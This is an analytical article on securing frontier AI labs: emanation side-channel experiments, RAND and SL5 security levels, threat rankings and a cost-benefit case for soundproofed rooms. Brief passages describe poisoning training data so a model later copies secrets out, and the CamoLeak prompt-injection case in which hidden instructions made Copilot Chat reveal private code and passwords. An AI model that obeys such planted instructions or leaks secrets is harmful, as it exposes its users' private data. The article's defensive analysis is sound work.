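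The hidden state also depends on the prompt, so the team trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state. The reconstruction contained the secret keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. In every test, though, the researchers asked the model to say "hello" and then the keyword, so the keyword also appeared in the output they were recording. The test doesn't show that an attacker could recover a long prompt whose words never appear in the answer.

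Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the computer to mark the start of the relevant calculation. They expect attackers to manage without these aids. They did not test GPUs, which they say may be harder to attack because GPUs run faster and do more at once. A thief attacking a secret model would also lack the public weights that made both the training and the final step possible.

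A recording of the model processing one token clearly showed its 16 main layers, one after another. A probe on hardware running a secret model might therefore reveal how many layers that model has.

For users of a cloud service, the network is probably the bigger worry. Alhalawani and colleagues cite Whisper Leak, a 2025 method that infers the topic of a prompt from the size and timing of encrypted data packets. Someone tapping a cable outside the data centre could try this without getting near the chips.

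### Thousands of chips at once

Neither experiment resembles a commercial data centre, but the one-metre result can give a rough idea of how distance and shielding affect the number of recordings needed. Doubling the distance in open space halves the signal, and a signal half as strong needs four times as many recordings. The table scales up from the 2 million recordings at 100 cm and assumes 1,000 recordings a second, which is a high rate because each one needs its own pass through the model.

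| Receiver | Recordings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, as in the experiment | 2 million | 33 minutes |
| 20 m, no shielding | 800 million | 9 days |
| 100 m, no shielding | 20 billion | 8 months |
| 1 m, with 40 dB of shielding | 20 billion | 8 months |
| 1 m, with 100 dB of shielding | 20 million billion | 600,000 years |

The attacker would end up with only the incomplete result described above, and that result was for a model with public weights and a single GPU in the room.

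In a data hall, neighbouring chips add noise at nearly the same frequencies. If one chip's radiation were about as strong as the background noise, a thousand neighbours at similar distances would multiply the recordings needed by about a thousand. An eavesdropper can use timing to separate one screen from many because the screen keeps sending the same picture. An accelerator, by contrast, combines its weights with new inputs on every pass, and small shifts in the GPU's scheduling make the recordings harder to line up.

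The attacker also has to know the inputs. In some of their tests, Horvath and colleagues filled each batch with copies of one input, but a commercial service mixes requests from different customers. A spy who sent chosen prompts as a customer wouldn't know which chips handled them or what else was in the batch. Large models are also spread over many chips, so each chip holds only part of the weights.

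Servers sit in metal cases inside metal racks, which weaken the signal further, although gaps for air and cables let some of it out. A state intelligence service would have better receivers than a university and could collect signals for months, but getting one slice of a model would still be much harder than anything in these experiments.

The power supply may leak information about the whole building more easily. Chips working together on a training run tend to raise and lower their power demand together, so someone measuring the site's power lines might learn when a run starts, pauses or fails. A rival could find that useful but would learn nothing about the weights from it.

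### RAND's view in 2024

These experiments came after RAND's study of how to protect model weights, in which Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model. They grouped side channels, including TEMPEST attacks, with wiretaps and attacks on networks that have no outside connection. Separate groups covered physical access (from planted devices to a military takeover), tampering by suppliers, and the recruitment of staff.

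The experts largely agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed more about side channels than about most other methods. The study's measures reflect this. At SL3, guards or staff routinely search data centres for unauthorised devices, and software stops authorised users from simply copying the weights. Protection against emanations starts only at SL4 and covers only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". SL4 also bans devices near the machines that store the weights and puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave them.

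The later experiments support that ban. Horvath, Alhalawani and their colleagues measured all their leaks within a metre of the chip, so a receiver hidden in the next rack is a more realistic threat than one across the street.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, chip companies and government specialists, published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as shielded buildings and new chip features.

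The machines that handle the weights of the most sensitive models go into *weight enclaves*, isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. The enclaves and everything else on that network sit in *red zones*, which follow the US rules for rooms used for secret information.

- **Building.** Red zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such window needs shielding and must not open. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and equipment on the power supply stops anyone from studying the machines through the power lines.
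- **Racks.** Racks that process protected models get their own shielding, to the NSA's 100 dB specification for metal rooms.
- **People.** Anyone in a red zone without an escort needs the highest level of vetting, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Visitors and suppliers always have an escort. Pairs of interlocking doors stop people from slipping in behind someone else.
- **Devices.** Wireless equipment, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing systems are banned.
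- **Hardware.** Staff X-ray critical parts before use and periodically afterwards. Accelerators keep their keys in a separate secure component, encrypt traffic between chips and detect tampering.
- **Outbound data.** Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, even if every other defence fails.

The limit on outbound data works because weights are much bigger than the answers a model gives. To make the theft of one terabyte take a year, a lab would set the limit at about 250,000 bits a second. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the link could carry about 15,000 tokens a second. That would serve about 300 conversations at once at 50 tokens a second each, perhaps enough for a lab's own researchers but far too few for a popular chatbot. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

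The same limit would let a 256-bit key out in a millisecond, so keys need their own protection. Searches at the door still matter because the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out in their pocket.

The two-person rule can also fail if an attacker recruits two people who are then paired with each other. Suppose a site pairs 200 staff at random for each shift, and two of them work for the attacker. The chance that they are paired on a given shift is 1 in 199, but over 250 shifts the chance that it happens at least once is about 70 per cent. The rule is still a large improvement, because the attacker must recruit two people instead of one and then wait. The site also needs cameras and access logs to monitor each pair.

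### What the draft leaves open

The task force has not settled several questions about emanations, including which TEMPEST zone a red zone should count as and whether racks need the full 100 dB of shielding. The earlier table shows why less might be enough. With 40 dB of shielding and 100 metres of controlled land, repeating the one-metre experiment would take about 200 trillion recordings, or more than 6,000 years at 1,000 a second. Lighter racks, if they were safe, would save a lot of metal and reduce cooling problems.

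The draft also doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how to separate shared power and cooling systems, or what the outbound limit should be. It says accelerators with the required protections may not be available in time.

The task force is also unsure about the people who would run the system. A private company can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government does, and the draft lets the company's own security chief approve its buildings. The task force asks whether this self-approval gives meaningful assurance. An outside inspector would have less reason to overlook a fault that is expensive to fix.

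Other standards for these buildings are also at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 as an initial draft for public comment.

### A data centre that only runs models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building with the narrower job of running finished models while protecting them from SL5 attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by *data diodes*, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Its designers would use mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between the parts.

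A one-way link helps because an attacker who sends malicious commands in gets no reply along the same path. But users still need answers, so some data has to leave, and the size of that outward channel matters as much here as it does in the SL5 draft.

RAND says that builders can start now with proven technology, but the claim is untested, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping. Because the buildings would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use. They would not suit training, where engineers change the software constantly.

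### Ranking the threats

The ranking below assumes a large data centre run by one AI company, with a state as the likely attacker. It is a judgement based on the evidence so far, weighing how much an attacker could gain from each method against how hard it is to carry out.

| Rank | Method | What it could yield | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technician or other insider | Weights on a drive, keys, a planted device | Already inside, with a reason to open machines |
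| 2 | Equipment altered before delivery or during repair | Keys, or weights if there is a fast way out | Sits where data is unencrypted, and is hard to find |
| 3 | Small computer planted on the network | Access to servers and their controls | Cheap, but a well-run network can refuse it |
| 4 | Probe or receiver hidden close to a chip | Keys, the model's design, perhaps some text | Works in experiments, but needs access to the rack |
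| 5 | Fake cell tower | A list of staff to recruit or hack | Easy to use, but only a first step |
| 6 | Receiver outside the building | Signs of activity, perhaps the model's design | Weak signal mixed with thousands of others |
| 7 | Microphones, lasers and cameras | Occasional remarks | Loud halls, no windows and few conversations |

Technicians come first because they can also use most of the other methods. A technician who replaces failed drives could take one in minutes, without needing 2 million recordings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders alongside states in its description of the threat. Encryption makes a stolen drive less useful, so a technician working for a state would also look for keys.

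Altered hardware ranks almost as high. A data centre receives thousands of machines, each with many parts that an attacker could change at a factory, in a warehouse or at a repair shop. X-raying a few samples may miss a change made to one machine. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of these sites and discourage buying such components from China. That would give the Chinese government fewer opportunities to alter parts, but wouldn't help with parts altered elsewhere. The outbound limit restricts an implant to sending out keys and other small secrets, unless someone collects the device.

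All of the first four methods can target encryption keys, and researchers have been extracting keys from chips for decades. Horvath and colleagues cite successful far-field experiments on AES, the most widely used cipher. Frequent key changes limit the damage from a stolen key, provided the lab re-encrypts the weights and the thief has no copy encrypted with the old key.

Collecting emanations from outside ranks low as a threat because each of the other routes gives more for less work. Anyone who could get a probe onto a chip would usually have easier things to steal. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most attacks by well-funded states never become public. Collecting emanations also leaves nothing behind, so it becomes relatively more attractive as a site closes off the easier routes.

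The order changes with the site. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts from the losses an owner wants to prevent and works back to the controls. It concludes that refining a general plan accurately takes subject specialists.

Leaking signals would move up to about third place in the ranking for a lab that rents part of a shared hall. Another customer's rack may stand a metre from the lab's own, with only a wire cage between them. Horvath and colleagues picked up a GPU's signals through glass at that distance, and the neighbour could leave a receiver running there for years without breaking in. The cheapest solution may be to rent a separate room.

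## Do research conversations at AI labs need embassy-grade protection?

Microphones rank last among the threats to a data centre, but in a research office, conversations can be worth stealing. Embassy-grade protection would mean soundproof, shielded rooms, regular searches for bugs, and strict rules about who may discuss what and where. A leading lab can probably justify that for one or two rooms. Protecting the whole office this way makes sense only if the lab expects a determined attack by a state, has already closed off easier ways to steal its secrets, and would lose a great deal if the attack succeeded.

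### Twenty experts and 44 attack routes

The most detailed public work on the question is the RAND study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. They adapted the method of RAND's earlier study of model weights. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with ten experts, and ten more contributed separately. The experts judged whether attackers at each grade, from OC1 to OC5, could carry out each method of attack, and how well defences would work. The team combined these yes-or-no judgements into scores on a five-point scale. Where the attackers' and defenders' scores were far apart, the team adjusted the security levels.

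The final list has 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Six of the methods are new. Three of these involve watching or listening from close by, and the other three are drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation, getting secrets from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

Watching and listening matter more for insights than for weights, because a spy may need only a conversation to learn an insight. A spy who wants the weights might overhear a password or learn who holds the keys, but would still have to get into the servers and copy a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in the notes for their analysis that a 30-minute call is enough to pass on an insight. They also count knowledge of what doesn't work, so overhearing a meeting about failed experiments could save a rival from repeating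 them.

The study doesn't include the experts' scores for how feasible each method is for each grade of attacker. It refers readers to Appendix D for them, but that appendix is about dividing up information inside a company, and no other appendix has them. Readers therefore can't check whether the experts thought a planted microphone was realistic for a criminal group or only for a state. The study does name some methods that the experts considered feasible even for amateurs, including badly configured systems, former employees and tampered software packages. The workshop participants ranked spying through people as the top threat.

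The panel also had little expertise in protecting rooms from eavesdropping. Four of the 20 experts had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, with some counted more than once. One specialised in radio attacks, and the list of specialities doesn't mention hidden microphones or soundproofing. The panel's views on passwords and software therefore deserve more weight than its views on room security.

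### What each level adds to a room

The insight security levels are cumulative, so a lab at ISL4 also meets every ISL3 requirement. The table lists only the measures that affect conversations and screens. The last column is a judgement based on how the attacks work and does not come from RAND.

| Level | What it adds | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it | Almost any method |
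| ISL3 | Blinds, film or partitions hide screens and whiteboards from outside, and staff lock papers away | Sound through the glass, or a hidden recorder |
| ISL4 | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive talks, noise on the windows, radio shielding, sensors for unexpected transmissions, searches on leaving | A recorder that an employee gets past the search, or the employee's memory |
| ISL5 | Rooms built to SCIF standards, and no discussion of insights anywhere else | Mainly people with access |

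The ISL3 window rule is meant to stop people looking in, with good reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a court case in which US drug agents used a telescope in 1980 to read the labels on containers in a flat across the street. But a covered window still vibrates when people talk, and covering it doesn't stop people inside the building from seeing sensitive information. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, also cited in the study, hired hackers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Privacy filters for screens don't appear until ISL4.

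The bigger gap at ISL3 is in protection against hidden recorders. The level is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, and an insider allegedly planted the recorder found behind a television at OpenAI in October 2026. Covering the windows would not have stopped it. The measures RAND adds at ISL3 include spot checks of staff workspaces and deep inspection of sensitive computers, but not searches of meeting rooms, which a lab aiming for ISL3 should add.

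At ISL4 the soundproof rooms are only for discussions of "extremely sensitive insights", and the shielding can go around a meeting room or a rack of servers, so a lab could meet this part of ISL4 with a few rooms. ISL5 changes how everybody works. Staff may not discuss insights outside approved areas, even privately, and they may have to live on site. Access is limited to people cleared by a single country. This would be especially hard on American labs because, according to Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security*, an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens. She also considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry.

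RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level, so a lab working towards ISL4 gets no advice on whether to build the soundproof room or deal with its laptops first. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also leaves labs a choice, because the SCIF rules that apply depend on whether a lab wants to protect its insights as well as its weights and keys.

### Why the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed on the lower levels, the danger from insiders and the need to divide up information, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and measures against leaking signals were necessary or worth the money. Most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how many people were on each side.

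Each group has probably seen a skewed sample of attacks. People who investigate computer break-ins work from logs, which wouldn't show a microphone hidden in a ceiling. Former intelligence officers know about operations that never became public, but many of those targeted governments, and the officers' agencies don't have to make a profit or compete with rivals for staff. American officials had much the same argument in the early 1990s about TEMPEST protection inside the United States, and the commission that reviewed it mostly sided with those who doubted the need for protection.

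The two positions are also compatible, because shielded rooms could be the only thing that stops a state from listening and still cost more than they save. According to the RAND team, experts on both sides generally didn't deny the need or the costs, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company. The study can't settle that because it doesn't estimate the value of any insight.

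### Would a bug get what easier routes can't?

One argument for protecting rooms is that a secret can be short enough to overhear. Thiergart says that algorithmic secrets can be just a couple of lines of code. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The strongest counterargument is that an employee can remember a secret this short, and protecting rooms doesn't stop the employee from passing it on. A spy also can't learn a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines by listening to a meeting, so eavesdropping mainly helps an attacker with engineers who can work out the missing details.

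A planted microphone picks up everyone in the room all the time, including on the day somebody announces an unexpected result, whereas an agent who befriends a researcher learns only what that person remembers and is willing to say. An infected phone on the table picks up the same conversations, and nobody has to enter the building to infect it. A lab that soundproofs a room but still allows phones inside stops the harder attack and leaves the easier one open. This is a reason to deal with phones first, though the room still has some use.

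The third argument is that a lab that waits for proof of eavesdropping would be exposed until its protection was finished, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building and approving ISL5 facilities can take years. *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, calls for protecting algorithmic secrets "starting yesterday". But a lab that builds early may end up with an expensive building designed for a way of working it has since abandoned. A cheaper approach is to choose interior rooms now and make provision for shielding whenever walls are open for other work, which keeps the option of full protection without paying for all of it yet.

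Labs may lose more secrets through people than through bugs. Researchers talk at conferences, and a rival that can hire them has little need for a microphone. But unlike with a bug, the lab knows when someone leaves, and the new employer gets only that person's knowledge, months later. Dividing up information limits the loss further. In one of RAND's invented examples, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, she gets a summary of the part she needs, so a bug in her team's meeting room would pick up only that summary. The same inexpensive measure limits the damage from eavesdroppers, thieves and departing staff.

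Laptops are easier targets than rooms. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, far more than a bug would pick up in months of meetings. The counterargument is that when a lab blocks the easiest route, attackers move to the next easiest. A soundproof room therefore does little for a lab while its laptops are poorly protected, but much more once they are secure.

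Insights also lose value over time. From 2012 to 2023, according to figures in the RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A technique that halves training costs is therefore worth roughly eight months of the field's progress. If a rival spends $50 million a month on training and would have found an equivalent technique on its own after eight months, stealing it on the first day saves $25 million a month for eight months, or $200 million. Stealing it six months later saves only $50 million. This loss of value is a good reason not to spend much on guarding old insights, but it also makes fast methods of theft more valuable. A microphone can pick up the idea on the day of the meeting, while a new employee who knows it may take half a year to arrive.

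### A break-even sum

A rough calculation shows which of these arguments matter most. The yearly benefit of a protected room is

a × b × c × L,

where a is the chance in a given year that someone would successfully eavesdrop on an ordinary room and hear something important, b is the share of such attempts that the protected room would stop, c is the chance that the attacker would not have got the same insight by another route, and L is the lab's loss. The room pays for itself if the result is higher than its yearly cost.

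All the figures here are assumptions. A 400-square-foot meeting room, at the top of the trade-press price range for SCIFs, costs $400,000, or $40,000 a year over ten years. Searches and upkeep add $100,000 a year. Ten researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to lockers and doors, or 625 hours a year in total. At $500 an hour, that time costs about $312,000 a year, far more than the $40,000 for construction. The total is roughly $450,000 a year.

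Protecting a whole office for 100 researchers, at 150 square feet each, would cost $15 million in construction, or $1.5 million a year over ten years. Upkeep adds $1 million a year. If the restrictions slow the researchers down by a tenth and each one costs $1 million a year, the lost work adds another $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million a year.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their invented training recipe as worth "hundreds of millions of dollars in compute savings". That is its value to someone who uses it. After a theft, the lab can still use the recipe and loses only part of its lead, so $100 million is a reasonable starting point for the loss. The table also covers a loss of $1 billion and assumes that protection stops 80 per cent of attempts.

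| Loss from one theft | Chance that the attacker had no other way in | One room pays if the yearly chance of eavesdropping is above | Whole office pays if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 11% | never |
| $100 million | 25% | 2.3% | 63% |
| $100 million | 75% | 0.8% | 21% |
| $1 billion | 25% | 0.2% | 6% |
| $1 billion | 75% | 0.08% | 2% |

Whether a protected room is worth its cost depends as much on how easily attackers could get the insight another way (the second column) as on the threat of eavesdropping. If a lab's laptops and passwords are so weak that 95 per cent of attackers would get the insight anyway, the room is worth its cost only if successful eavesdropping would happen at least about once in nine years without it. If the lab has closed most of the other routes, once in 130 years is enough. The sceptics at the workshop are therefore probably right about a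 lab with weak computer security, but the intelligence officers' case gets stronger as that security improves.

Nobody knows the real chance of eavesdropping. If five leading labs have been worth bugging for five years, the alleged attempt at OpenAI is one publicly known case in 25 lab-years, or 4 per cent per lab per year. This estimate is very crude, since it leaves out bugs that nobody found but counts an attempt that may have picked up nothing useful. At 4 per cent, protecting one room is worth the cost in every row except the first, and protecting the whole office is worth it only in the last.

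The calculation also assumes that people hold their sensitive conversations in the protected room. If half of them happen in the canteen or at someone's desk, the benefit halves and the threshold in the second row rises from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, so the room has to be easy to book and close to the team.

### What labs do now

No lab publishes its security level, so the estimates come from people who work with the labs. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate based on the scale for model weights. Most leading labs were probably finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on parts of SL4, and some were well behind. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes "major cyber and physical security gaps" that a competent adversary could easily exploit. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former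 member of Anthropic's security team said that AI companies were not on course to withstand top state attackers but that the problem was solvable.

These judgements broadly agree, but they come from people who want more spending on security, and the two talks rely on private knowledge that outsiders can't check. They are also at least partly out of date, because labs have since tightened their security. If Thiergart was roughly right, most labs were at least one full level below the level at which RAND calls for soundproof rooms, and many probably still had weaknesses that were cheaper to fix.

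OpenAI's office security has had the most press coverage. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, the company used a policy called "information tenting" while developing its o1 model in 2024. Only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some found the rule almost unworkable, and one person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." The company later refined the policy. The offices also have fingerprint scanners and security airlocks, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

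Maginative links the tighter security to allegations of "knowledge theft" by the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* lists algorithmic secrets among the things the company's research systems must protect, but says protecting unreleased weights is paramount.

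The tenting rule and the scanners control which employees can hear a conversation. They do little against a device planted by someone with access. Tenting may even help an eavesdropper, because it moves the most valuable conversations out of the open office into a few closed rooms. But it also makes protection cheaper, because the lab can focus searches and soundproofing on those rooms.

The recorder at OpenAI is the clearest public case of an alleged attempt to bug an AI lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrated planted devices with the carved seal in Moscow and the cabinet room in Dili. The shortage of public cases involving labs is weak evidence that the labs are safe. If each bug had a one-in-ten chance of being found and made public, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of ten bugs became public. A company that is raising money also has reasons to keep quiet about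 a bug it finds. But the shortage does count against the idea that crude bugging of labs is common, because cleaning, electrical work and office moves would probably have exposed more devices by now.

A lab can also look for leaks without finding the device. At ISL4, RAND suggests *canary traps*, slightly different versions of a secret given to different groups. If one version turns up outside, the lab knows which group to investigate. The same method would work with speech. A team could mention a different false number in each of three meeting rooms and see whether a rival tries any of them, though this might take a long time.

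### When AI agents do the research

If AI agents take over more of the experiments, more of a lab's know-how will be in writing. A human researcher might try an idea, see it fail and mention it over lunch, while an agent usually leaves a record of the instructions, the code, the result and the next attempt. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly meant for labs close to fully automated AI research, with agents running experiments in confined parts of the protected network.

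Those records would be much larger than anything a microphone could collect. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second for eight hours writes 1.44 million tokens. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 12,000 tokens an hour, so the agent's eight hours of output equal about 120 hours of talk. A thief could also search the records for every experiment that beat the previous best.

The logs are on servers, where encryption, access rules and monitoring all work better than they do on speech. But limits on outbound data protect logs much less than they protect weights. At 250,000 bits a second, the example limit for a weight enclave, sending out a full day's logs from 1,000 such agents (about 3 gigabytes) would take 27 hours. Sending out a written summary with as many words as a half-hour call would take less than a second.

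Agents can also leak secrets within the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest lines from a project that the user isn't cleared to see. They cite a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. ISL4's ban on outside assistants doesn't solve this, because a lab's own agents can leak secrets in the same way if they have wider access than the people who use them.

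People will still need to talk, because they choose which problems to work on and have to discuss what the agents found. Five people reviewing a week's work by 1,000 agents may say more of value in an hour than a department used to say in a month. That would strengthen the case for protecting the room where they meet and weaken the case for shielding offices where people mostly read. For the logs, RAND's ISL4 measures include copies that expire automatically, so a thief who gets in could take only recent records instead of several years of experiments.
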